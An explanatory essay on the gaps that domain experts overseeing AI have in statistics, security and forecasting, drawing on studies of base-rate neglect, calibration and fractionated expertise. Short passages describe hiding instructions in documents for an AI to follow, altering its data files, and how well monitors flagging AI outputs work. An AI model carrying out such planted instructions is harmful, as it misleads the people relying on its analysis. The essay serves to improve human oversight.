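# Domain experts as overseers of AI: gaps in statistics, security and forecasting

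## What does a domain expert need to know to oversee an AI?

Human oversight of AI means that people check what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. The person who does this, the *overseer*, can accept, correct or reject the system's outputs. Organisations often give the job to a *domain expert*, someone with training and experience in the subject of the output, such as a doctor for medical advice, a virologist for answers about viruses or a programmer for code. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes such people's work as shifting from performing tasks themselves to overseeing AI-generated outputs.

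An overseer needs to know the domain. Crowd workers can label simple images, but *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) points out that they cannot reliably say whether health advice is clinically appropriate, because they lack the structured knowledge this requires. It is much less clear whether domain knowledge is enough, because judging an AI's output can also take skill in reasoning about probabilities, attackers or the future, and a specialist may have had little training in any of these.

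### One analysis, four judgments

Drug trials are a convenient example because companies are already handing parts of this work to AI. Fick and Erman (2026), in *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials, regulatory submissions*, report that the Danish antibody developer Genmab plans to use agents built on Anthropic's chatbot Claude to analyse trial data and produce tables, figures and study reports. The drugmaker Novo Nordisk has an agent that writes and runs its own code on clinical trial data, then drafts an analysis. According to Healthcare Digital's *Microsoft & Novo Nordisk*, biostatisticians and subject experts validate the agent's outputs before these influence major decisions.

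In a hypothetical example, a pharmacologist has to approve an AI's short analysis of a migraine tablet trial. Twelve of the 20 patients on the drug improved, compared with seven of the 20 on placebo. The AI concludes that the drug works, explains how, and recommends a larger trial in a broader group of patients.

Much of this falls within the pharmacologist's expertise, such as whether enough of the drug reaches the receptor at this dose, whether the side effects fit the drug's class, and whether the proposed mechanism is right. Suppose the AI got all of the pharmacology right.

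The strength of the evidence that the drug works also depends on the sample size. The two groups differ by 25 percentage points, but with 20 patients in each, the standard error of that difference (the typical size of its chance variation) is about 15 points. A rough 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, therefore runs from about −5 to +55 points. The tablet may help a great deal or do nothing. An expert can't tell which from knowledge of receptors, and a convincing mechanism may even make the conclusion look better supported than it is.

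An overseer also needs to know where the numbers came from. The AI read the trial data from files, perhaps including papers it found on the web. Someone with access to those files could have changed a few entries in the data table, or hidden instructions in a document for the AI to follow. A competent attacker would pick plausible values, so a pharmacologist can't rely on whether the values look plausible. It is more useful to check who could write to each file and whether the table still matches the original patient records. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists spotting malicious manipulation as part of oversight, alongside detecting inaccurate outputs.

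Finally, the recommendation includes a forecast that the effect will hold in patients unlike the first forty. The pharmacologist can list reasons why it might not, such as slower metabolism in older people or interactions with other medicines. Turning that list into a probability also requires starting from how often promising small trials hold up in larger ones, adjusting for the particulars of this drug, and committing to a number. A person's probabilities are well *calibrated* if they match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. A pharmacologist could know every relevant fact about the tablet and still be poorly calibrated, for example by giving a 90% chance to things that happen 60% of the time.

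Statistics, security and forecasting are *adjacent reasoning skills* here, meaning skills that the judgment needs but that the domain does not teach well. Which skills are adjacent depends on the person. A biostatistician reading the same analysis as a pharmacologist would understand the confidence interval well but the receptor less well. The boundary is also blurry, since pharmacologists learn some statistics, and some learn a lot.

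Drug regulators divide the review of a new drug among specialists. FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities*, which describes how the US regulator examines new drug applications, assigns the clinical studies to a medical officer and the animal studies to a pharmacology and toxicology specialist. A statistician checks whether the studies followed their protocols and analysis plans, and also analyses the safety and efficacy data. Nobody on the core team has tampering or forecasting as a stated speciality, although the team can consult other groups. The medical officer's evaluation of the investigators who supplied the data is probably the closest thing to a security check. A person overseeing an AI's analysis alone has to cover all of these areas.

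### Judging an output and judging a system

So far the pharmacologist has made an *item-level judgment* about whether one output is right. An overseer may also have to make a *system-level judgment* about how reliable or dangerous the AI is as a whole. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, draws this distinction for software that matches applicants to jobs. A reviewer can look at individual matches or monitor the algorithm's performance. Long-term discrimination is a system-level risk, because each match may look defensible even when the pattern across thousands does not.

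A pilot in Utah moves doctors in stages from judging individual prescriptions to judging the AI that issues them. Nolla Health's AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments. Under the plan described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, a physician reviews the prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them. After that, physicians review a sample once a week. At the start, the physician has to decide whether a cream suits a patient. By the end, the decision is closer to whether a handful of acceptable prescriptions justifies leaving the system alone for another week, which requires knowledge of sampling as well as dermatology.

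Judgments of individual outputs can also support claims about a whole system. Nolla Health, for example, reports that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. This figure measures agreement, which equals accuracy only if the clinicians noticed every error and were right whenever they objected.

Gaube and colleagues would often have different people judge individual outputs and the system's overall performance. In their framework, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on a specific patient in real time, while a system designer watches for drift, a gradual change in the model's performance, across many cases. But they also allow one person to hold both roles, and a radiologist who reports a pattern of odd outputs has begun to do so.

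### Ways to get it wrong

An overseer's *catch rate* is the share of real errors that they detect. A high catch rate can be misleading on its own, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but also rejects all the correct work. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore use two measures from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out signals from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors. Response bias is how readily they report one, given the same evidence. Warning the pharmacologist to be more suspicious mainly changes their response bias, so they catch more errors but also reject more good analyses. Teaching them to read a confidence interval should raise their sensitivity.

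Overseers can also give a machine's output too much weight, which is called *automation bias*, or too little, which is called *automation neglect*. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs after an AI's recommendation, uses the second term. The right weight depends on how often the AI is right about that kind of question. This is a system-level matter, so an overseer who misjudges the system may not know which of the two errors they are making. The same pharmacologist could make both in one sitting, overruling the AI on the mechanism out of professional pride and accepting its statistics without checking them.

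*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires overseers of high-risk systems to be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, but there is no matching clause on under-reliance. The article also doesn't specify which skills overseers need to interpret output correctly.

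An overseer can miss an error for reasons other than a missing skill. Faas and colleagues, following earlier work by Sarah Sterz and others, list four things that an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise and reduce a risk, self-control (which an exhausted person lacks) and the intention to do the job properly. Reasoning skills from adjacent fields, such as statistics, are part of knowledge, so a statistics course would not help much if a doctor approves a bad output because of exhaustion at the end of a long shift.

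A gap in knowledge can affect oversight at different steps. In the framework of Gaube and colleagues, information about a problem must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The pharmacologist saw the number 20 in the trial report but did not draw the right conclusion from it, which is a failure of interpretation. With the altered data table, the pharmacologist may never have thought to look at the file's history, which would be a failure to notice.

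### What a gap costs

A gap in skills next to the domain can matter more than a gap inside it. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that an AI's outputs contain 100 errors. Seventy are domain errors, of which the overseer catches 80%. The other 30 are adjacent errors, in statistics, security or forecasting, of which the overseer catches 20%. The overseer therefore catches 56 + 6 = 62 errors. Better domain expertise could raise that total to at most 70 + 6 = 76, while bringing the adjacent skills up to the current level of the domain skills would raise it to 56 + 24 = 80.

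| Overseer | Domain errors caught (of 70) | Adjacent errors caught (of 30) | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 80% and 20% | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Domain catch rate raised to 95% | 66.5 | 6 | 72.5 |
| Adjacent catch rate raised to 80% | 56 | 24 | 80 |

A domain expert who caught all 70 domain errors would still catch only 76 errors in total. Raising the domain catch rate by one percentage point catches 0.7 more errors, compared with 0.3 for the adjacent catch rate, but the expert has little room left to improve in the domain and a great deal outside it.

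The result depends on the mix of errors. With the same catch rates, the two improvements are equally valuable when 20 of the 100 errors are adjacent. If only 10 are, the better domain expert catches more errors, 87.5 compared with 80. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful, although one tampered source could do more harm than a dozen dosage errors. It leaves out good outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects and the cost of either improvement.

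At the starting point, the overseer misses 38 errors, 24 of them in adjacent fields such as statistics and security. Of the 62 errors the overseer catches, 56 are domain errors, about nine in ten. Overseers who judge the AI by the errors they catch would therefore wrongly conclude that it rarely makes mistakes in statistics or security, because they miss most of the mistakes it makes there.

### A different gap from the usual one

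AI safety researchers have studied the limits of human judges mainly as part of work on *scalable oversight*, which covers methods that help people judge AI systems more capable than themselves. In one such method, debate, AI models argue for and against an answer and a human decides. In another, an AI critic points out flaws for the human to consider. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer the name "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also mean checking a very large number of outputs. Most experiments in this field use judges who lack domain knowledge. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out the standard design, called sandwiching, in which the AI is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the AI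 without the experts' help, and the experts mark the result at the end.

In that design the experts have, by definition, all the skills or knowledge they need to oversee the task. The pharmacologist with the migraine trial is neither an expert in this sense nor a non-expert, having the domain knowledge but lacking some of the other skills or knowledge the task requires. Splitting up the work does not remove this difficulty. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), current protocols divide a hard task into subtasks and assume that a single human can judge each of them clearly and correctly. But if the pharmacologist were given the trial analysis's four questions one at a time, the question about sample size would be no easier to judge.

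How much this matters in practice depends on two things that can't be worked out by arithmetic: how large the gaps in statistics, security and forecasting are among the specialists who do this work, and what can compensate for them, whether a second kind of expert, training, a check built into the software or help from another AI.

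## Why does expertise in one field not bring the skills next to it?

A pharmacologist may have read trial reports for twenty years and still misjudge a sample of 20 patients. Experience builds skill only under certain conditions, which Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had run experiments in which people's intuitive judgments went wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuitive judgments went right. They came from rival schools of research and expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed.

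### What practice can teach

Their first condition is that the situation contains valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what is happening or about to happen. The second is that the person can learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could pick out babies with a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't describe how, but interviewers later drew out the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. Infected babies look different, and the nurses had seen enough sick babies to learn the difference.

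A stock trader also gets plenty of practice and feedback, but stock trading doesn't meet the first condition. If public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it, so traders can learn very little from experience. Kahneman and Klein don't require certainty, though. Good poker players lose many hands, but they still get better at choosing bets with practice.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing his hands between patients. He was infecting them, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

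### A rash, a base rate, an attacker and a five-year forecast

Suppose a doctor diagnoses an itchy, scaly patch of skin as eczema and prescribes a steroid cream. The evidence is visible and looks much the same from one patient to the next. If the diagnosis is right, the patch usually fades within a few weeks. If the patch is really a fungal infection, the cream tends to make it worse and the patient comes back. The doctor can connect that outcome to one decision, and after a few hundred patients will have learned a good deal about rashes.

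Now suppose the doctor has to judge how common a disease is among people who come in with a certain complaint, before any test. This *base rate* can't be learned from a single patient, because a patient who turns out to have the disease is compatible with a rate of 5% and also with one of 10%. The doctor would have to count cases over many patients. If the true rate is 10%, a group of 40 patients will include four cases on average, but there is about a 22% chance that it includes two or fewer, and two is the average at a rate of 5%. The doctor may also never learn many of the outcomes, because patients move on to a specialist or don't return.

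Attackers are even harder to learn about. A doctor who accepts an altered data file usually sees no more sign of trouble than one who accepts a sound file. Accepting files unchecked produces a long run of apparent successes, so the bad habit looks as good as the typhoid physician's did. The cues also don't stay valid for long, because an attacker who learns what reviewers look for can change methods.

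A doctor who makes five-year forecasts one after another can complete only six in a 30-year career. The doctor could make dozens at once, but would still wait five years to learn from the first result, and by then the treatments may have changed. A single outcome also reveals little about whether a probability was right, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Some kinds of forecasting may not be learnable at all. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasting in this group because the experts Philip Tetlock studied did no better at it than newspaper readers.

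### Skill in part of a job

A doctor can be an expert on one question and close to a beginner on the next. Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers studying experts' competence had paid too little attention to the tasks experts perform. Kahneman and Klein report that Shanteau's review found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did some tasks well and others badly.

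Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and believe it is the rule among professionals. Auditors may be good with hard data, such as the money customers owe a firm, and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Spotting fraud is similar to spotting the altered data file, since fraudsters also try to make their numbers look normal. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will do well commercially but have no skill in judging whether its shares are underpriced.

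A job title or a reputation doesn't show which parts of the job a person is good at. Larrick and Feiler note in *Expertise in Decision Making* that some research identifies experts by peer nomination, whereas their own definition requires superior performance that the person can reproduce. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a paper from the evaluation company Forum AI, cites Shanteau as well as Kahneman and Klein to support using experts to judge AI. It suggests that important tasks in diagnosis, intelligence analysis and financial risk assessment may meet the conditions for sound intuition. Shanteau's lists make that doubtful for intelligence analysts and only partly true for physicians. Forum AI doesn't rely on domain knowledge alone, though. Before candidates join a panel, the company gives them practice cases to see how carefully they reason.

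### Researchers and small samples

Researchers who use statistics all the time can still misjudge them. For *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971), Tversky and Kahneman gave a questionnaire to people at meetings of the American Psychological Association and the Mathematical Psychology Group. One question described an experiment on 20 subjects that had confirmed a theory with a statistically significant result, and asked how likely a further group of 10 subjects was to give a significant result by itself. The median answer was 85%. A much better answer is about 48%, and only nine of the 84 respondents answered between 40% and 60%.

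The first result was 2.23 standard errors from zero. Halving the sample makes the standard error √2 times larger, so if the true effect is exactly as large as the first experiment found, the expected result in the second group is 2.23/√2, or about 1.58 standard errors from zero. This is just below the question's significance threshold of 1.645, so the chance of a significant result is about 47%. Allowing for uncertainty about the true effect raises this to 48%, and a researcher who already doubted the theory should give a lower figure.

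Tversky and Kahneman call the underlying mistake a belief in the *law of small numbers*. People expect small samples to resemble the population they come from as closely as large samples do.

Working researchers see their results vary, but the answers to another survey question suggest why this experience doesn't correct the belief. In the question, a student finds a striking effect in 40 animals, then repeats the experiment with 20 more. The second effect is in the same direction and two-thirds as large, but not significant. The most popular advice, from 30 respondents, was to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups, although it was well within what chance would produce. A researcher who explains away every such difference never sees how much results vary by chance. The pharmacologist could easily do this too, by blaming the older patients if a larger trial of the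 migraine tablet disappoints.

Mathematical psychologists gave nearly the same answers as the other respondents, and Kahneman and Klein recall that two respondents had written statistics textbooks. These people knew the rules but did not apply them. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that anyone could unlearn the intuition and recommended calculating instead. They surveyed only people who attended two meetings, but later evidence points the same way. *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017) reports experiments with incentives in which people overestimated how often short runs of coin flips come out balanced and underestimated how often large samples come out close to even.

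### Do experts know where their skill ends?

A missing skill does less harm if the overseer knows it is missing and asks for help. Kahneman and Klein doubt that people can tell by introspection whether a confident hunch comes from skill. Confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, so several sources that repeat the same weak claim can make a person very sure of it. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists seem to be better at recognizing their limits. They typically resist answering questions outside their area, perhaps because they work with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error.

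*Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* (Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues, 2023) compared confidence with accuracy in an online quiz. Of the 898 participants, 522 were French-speaking medical students, 203 were physicians, and 173 were residents or foreign students. They judged whether 12 statements were true, six about vaccine efficacy and six about p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. Participants answered by moving a slider towards "correct" or "incorrect", and its distance from the centre gave their confidence from 0 to 100. Depending on the statement, 28% to 91% of participants were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Median confidence was 88 for right answers and 67 for wrong ones.

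In a third exercise, Lakhlifi and colleagues asked participants to estimate the chance that a person with a positive COVID-19 test has the disease. Only 15% of the 681 participants came close, yet median confidence was 80. About half gave a figure near one of the test's two accuracy rates, which measure something else. These participants were roughly as confident as those who got it right. The researchers also asked whether people would look for help with such a problem in real life.

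| Answer to the test question | Would look for help |
|---|---|
| Right | 72% |
| Wrong, near one of the test's accuracy rates | 75% |
| Wrong in another way | 84% |

Most people would have looked for help, but those who had made the common mistake were hardly more likely to do so than those who didn't need it.

On the first two exercises, participants were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so their confidence was still informative. The difference was 32.5 points among people who got three of the 12 statements right, but only 14.2 points among those who got eight right. Participants who knew more were also more confident in their mistakes, which is a problem for anyone who picks overseers by their test scores. However, the participants were volunteers, and nobody checked that they were clinicians. Lakhlifi and colleagues also acknowledge that their choice of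 questions may have made overconfidence more likely.

Clinicians seem to feel more confident reading statistical results than judging the methods behind them. Ganasegeran, Ch’ng and colleagues surveyed 201 clinicians at a Malaysian hospital for *Clinicians’ Perceived Understanding of Biostatistical Results in the Medical Literature* (2019). Of these, 79% were completely confident interpreting p-values, but only 6% were completely confident judging whether a study had used the right statistical procedure. The survey didn't test whether their confidence was justified. A person overseeing an AI's trial analysis has to judge the procedure as well as read the result.

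In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2018) uses the title phrase for experts passing judgment in a field where they lack competence. Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize for chemistry, did this when he promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease. Trespassing is harder to notice when a question needs evidence or skills from more than one field. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions. Whether the migraine tablet works is one of them, because answering it takes statistics as well as pharmacology.

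Ballantyne considers three defences of trespassing: that the other field has nothing relevant to add, that the expert's own evidence already settles the matter, and that the expert's skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks specialists can rarely use any of them, so they should usually either learn the other field or stop being confident. They can sometimes answer a narrower question instead, as the pharmacologist would by vouching only for the drug's mechanism, but an overseer who must approve or reject the whole analysis can't. Ballantyne's advice also helps only people who realise they are trespassing, and the French survey suggests that many would not. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers allow, but only for people with a good sense of how and to whom they should defer, which an overseer could also lack.

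### What graduate training changes

Skills sometimes carry over. Ballantyne describes a classic experiment in which boys shot at an underwater target. Those who had first heard an explanation of how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. A general principle helped them with a new case, and statistical principles might help in the same way.

Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, tested reasoning in graduate students of medicine, law, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan. They compared first-year with third-year students and retested some of the first-years two years later, including 87 in medicine and 18 in chemistry. Some problems were about research and others about everyday life. In one, a student has to choose between two colleges. Friends with long experience prefer the first,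 but the student likes the second better after a one-day visit. To answer well, respondents had to recognise that one day is a small sample. Another problem described a 35% rise in sightings of bald eagles, and respondents had to see that more people might simply have been watching birds.

The medical and psychology students improved significantly in both comparisons, and the law and chemistry students did not. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to subject matter. Medicine and psychology deal with causes that only make an effect more likely, so their students learn about samples and control groups, whereas chemistry deals mostly with causes that produce their effects every time. A separate group of 129 medical students did no better when they retook the test after six weeks, so practice doesn't explain the gains. A replication at the University of California, Los Angeles left out medicine,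 so the medical result comes from one university.

This is good evidence against the idea that domain training never teaches statistical reasoning. It is compatible with the errors of Tversky and Kahneman's psychologists, since people can improve a lot and still make mistakes. The Michigan students could also take as long as they liked over problems in a reasoning test, while the psychologists gave an intuitive estimate. *Training and Dual Processes in Human Thinking* (Neilens, 2005) found that teaching people about sample size eliminated bias only in their written justifications. In the French survey, participants with more background in mathematics or research did better on p-values but no better on the COVID-19 test question. Training seems to teach people a rule they can use when they stop to think, without changing their first impression much.

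### Missing training and missing feedback

Training could therefore close much of the gap in statistics. The rules are known, and a person can get an answer at once by calculating it, without years of experience. A pharmacologist who calculates the confidence interval for the migraine trial doesn't need good intuitions about samples of 20, but does have to remember to do the calculation. But no course can teach base rates such as how common a disease is in a particular clinic, or how often a particular AI is wrong about a particular kind of question, so somebody has to find them by following up the cases and counting.

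In security, the larger problem is a lack of feedback. A short course could teach the pharmacologist to ask who could have edited a file, which would help with the altered data table. But everyday work would still not show whether the pharmacologist can spot an attack, unless someone stages one and reveals it afterwards.

How easily experts can learn to forecast depends on how far ahead they are forecasting. A teacher can explain why a forecast should start from a base rate, and forecasters can score themselves on questions that resolve within weeks or months, but nobody can get prompt feedback on a five-year forecast. Success with short-term questions may even make experts overconfident about long-term ones. Kahneman and Klein suggest that professionals gain confidence from feedback on short-term judgments and carry it over to long-term ones, where they have had little chance to learn.

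## What statistical mistakes do experts make with a single AI output?

An AI's output often includes a probability, such as that of a disease, or a warning from a monitoring system, and the overseer has to decide how much it should change their mind. Experts often ignore how common the problem is (*base-rate neglect*). They also tend to count the same evidence twice when they and the AI have looked at the same material (*correlation neglect*).

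### A positive test for a rare disease

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals a question that researchers still use. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%, meaning 5% of people without the disease test positive. If someone tests positive and you know nothing else about them, what is the chance that they have the disease?

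Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease. Even if the test never misses a case, about 50 of the other 999 will also test positive, so only one in 51 positive results is real, or about 2%. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

P(disease | positive) = P(positive | disease) × P(disease) / [P(positive | disease) × P(disease) + P(positive | healthy) × P(healthy)]

With the numbers from the question, this is (1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999), or about 0.02. The question doesn't give the test's sensitivity, the share of sick people who test positive, so the calculation assumes it is 1. A lower sensitivity would make the answer smaller.

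Only 11 of the 60 people (18%) gave the right answer, while 27 gave the most common one, 95%. Manrai and colleagues repeated the question in 2014 with 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that 14 (23%) answered correctly and that 95% was again the most common answer. Subtracting the false positive rate from 100% gives 95%, but this is the chance that a healthy person tests negative, which does not depend on the base rate of 1 in 1,000.

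The right answer is the test's *positive predictive value*, the share of positive results that are correct. For the same test, it can vary widely with how common the condition is. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) gives the example of a rapid COVID-19 test that detects 80% of infections and gives a false positive for 2% of uninfected people. If 0.05% of the people tested are infected, 2% of the positive results are correct, compared with 81.6% if 10% are infected.

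Surgeons did little better when they could choose from a list of answers. In *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026) wrote eight clinical scenarios, each with four answers ranked by how closely they followed Bayes' rule. Of 153 surgeons, 142 answered at least one scenario. They chose the fully Bayesian answer 29% of the time, hardly more than the 25% expected by chance, although they chose the least Bayesian answer only 9% of the time. In one scenario, a patient who was unlikely to have a problem with the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, had a positive CT scan. Only 11% of the surgeons gave the low base rate its proper weight.

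Parisien and colleagues accept that some of the in-between answers may be sensible adaptations to the situation, but they consider the scaphoid result genuine base-rate neglect. Most of these surgeons worked in academic practice and had over 15 years of experience, and the researchers suspect surgeons in general would do worse.

Clinical experience doesn't reliably help doctors interpret diagnostic information. The systematic review *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information* covers two studies in which qualified doctors did no better than medical students. In another, 29% of newly qualified doctors gave accurate estimates, compared with 15% of more experienced ones. Research experience did help in two studies. Hefter and colleagues found that 30 physicians scored no better than 56 psychology and medical students on a measure combining accuracy with confidence. Among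 the physicians, specialists and senior physicians scored better than residents, but the two groups had only 19 and 11 people.

### When a monitor flags an AI's output

The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that checks an AI's outputs. Suppose 1% of the outputs are wrong, and the monitor flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones. So only 90 of the 585 flagged outputs, about 15%, are wrong. An overseer who rejected every flagged output would discard more than five correct outputs for each wrong one.

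| Share of outputs that are wrong | Flags per 10,000 outputs | Real errors among them | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,350 | 900 | 67% |
| 1% | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 509 | 9 | 2% |

The monitor is equally good in all three rows. If the AI improves and the monitor stays the same, each flag is less likely to be a real error, so an overseer who learned to trust flags on an older system will trust them too much on a better one. Making the monitor more sensitive hardly helps. Even if it caught every wrong output in the middle row, only 17% of its flags would be real errors. Reducing its false alarms from 5% to 1% instead would raise the share to 48%.

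An overseer shouldn't ignore the flags either. In the middle row, a flagged output is about 15 times as likely to be wrong as an average one, while only about one in 1,000 unflagged outputs is wrong. A flag is a good reason to look more closely at an output before deciding whether to reject it.

An expert's objection to an AI output is more likely to be justified when the AI is wrong more often. Suppose a doctor objects to 90% of an AI's wrong outputs and, by mistake, to 5% of its correct ones. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, only 15% of the doctor's objections are justified. If it is wrong 10% of the time, 67% are. The doctor's medical knowledge is the same in both cases, but a doctor who doesn't know the AI's error rate can't tell how much to trust an objection.

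Experts make a similar mistake when they read research results. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* (2011) describes a quiz that asked 246 physicians at US teaching hospitals what a p-value below 0.05 in a drug study shows. The options included that the drug has an effect and that it probably has one. The right answer was "none of the above", and 93% of the physicians did not confidently choose it.

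Suppose an AI analyses trials of 1,000 compounds, of which 50 work. If the trials detect 80% of the compounds that work, 40 of these will give a significant result. So will about 48 of the 950 that don't work, because 5% of ineffective compounds pass the test by chance. A significant result is therefore more likely to be a false positive than a true one. A pharmacologist who approves the AI's summary of one such trial needs to know how many trials it was selected from and how many of the compounds were likely to work.

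### Are the word problems to blame?

Doctors aren't usually given three percentages when they see a patient, so their answers to a word problem may reveal little about how they practise. To test this, Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024) gave 414 family physicians in Istanbul both a word problem and six realistic clinical scenarios, in interviews reported in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*. The median answer to the word problem was 95%, when the right answer was 2%. In the scenarios, which gave no rates, the physicians estimated the chance of disease before a test and after a positive or negative result.

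The physicians also overestimated the chance of colorectal cancer after a positive stool test. Their median estimate was 40%, while the researchers' reference figure, taken from clinical guidelines, was 0.74%. They seem to have badly overestimated the base rate rather than neglected it. Before the test, their median estimate was already 5%, compared with a reference figure of 0.06%.

This is easiest to see with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A test result multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strong the evidence is. According to the reference figures, a positive stool test multiplies the odds of colorectal cancer by about 12. This raises a 5% chance of cancer to about 40%, which was the physicians' median answer. The same calculation for cervical cancer gives 42%, and they answered 50%.

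The physicians did much worse on pneumonia. A positive X-ray should have raised their own estimate of 20% to only about 24%, but they answered 85%. They also left their estimate for colorectal cancer at 5% after a negative test, when it should have fallen below 2%. These are medians for the whole group, so they don't show how any one physician reasoned.

The realistic scenarios therefore support part of the objection. Word problems can exaggerate how badly doctors update their beliefs. But doctors can still reach a very wrong conclusion if they start from the wrong base rate.

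Another reply is that people reason well enough but percentages confuse them. *Natural frequencies* present the same information as counts of cases. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* uses a well-known problem about breast cancer screening, in which 1% of women have cancer, the mammogram detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of women without cancer get a false positive. In counts, 100 of 10,000 women have cancer and 80 of them test positive, as do 950 of the 9,900 women without cancer. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is 80 out of 1,030, or 7.8%. The counts already include the base rate, so the reader only has to add and divide.

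Presenting the numbers as counts instead of probabilities makes a large difference. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students solved 7% of problems correctly with probabilities and 45% with counts. On the simplest of the four tasks, the share rose from 1% to 59%. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, which defends the view that the format is at fault, cites a study of 160 gynaecologists in which 21% could solve the mammogram problem from percentages and 87% could after learning to translate them into counts.

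Counts help, but many people still get the answer wrong. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which counts raised the share of correct answers from 4% to 24%. In their own experiment, many participants turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating, which made the problem harder again. The gynaecologists' 87% also came from teaching them a method, not only from rewording the question. *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference* notes that no single remedy has worked consistently across tasks and groups of people.

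The success of natural frequencies is good evidence that experts can learn this reasoning, but it doesn't show that they do it at work. Numbers at work usually come as percentages, which is why Hefter and colleagues used percentages in their test. Also, nobody can turn a monitor's flags into counts until someone has measured how often it misses errors and raises false alarms.

### Radiologists with an AI better than most of them

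*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is a stronger test of practice because it gave working experts real cases and a real AI. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The AI, a model called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each of several conditions. Its only input was the X-ray, while the radiologists could sometimes also see the patient's clinical history, including the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

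The experiment had a two-by-two design, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the clinical history:

| | No AI predictions | AI predictions |
|---|---|---|
| **No clinical history** | X-ray only | X-ray and AI |
| **Clinical history** | X-ray and history | X-ray, history and AI |

Of the radiologists, 159 read 15 patients' cases under each of the four experimental conditions and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. For each medical condition, the radiologists estimated the probability that the patient had it and, unless they had ruled it out, decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

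Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the judgment of five chest specialists from Mount Sinai, a hospital in New York, as the correct answer. Each specialist had at least ten years' experience and read every X-ray together with the clinical history. The researchers counted a condition as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%. Accuracy in this study therefore means agreement with the five specialists, who could be wrong.

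By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists at detecting the two main types of condition, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance of rating a patient with the condition as more likely to have it than a patient without it. The AI scored 0.85, where guessing scores 0.5. Combining its predictions with the radiologists' in the best possible way would have scored 0.88, so the radiologists' predictions contained some information that the AI's lacked.

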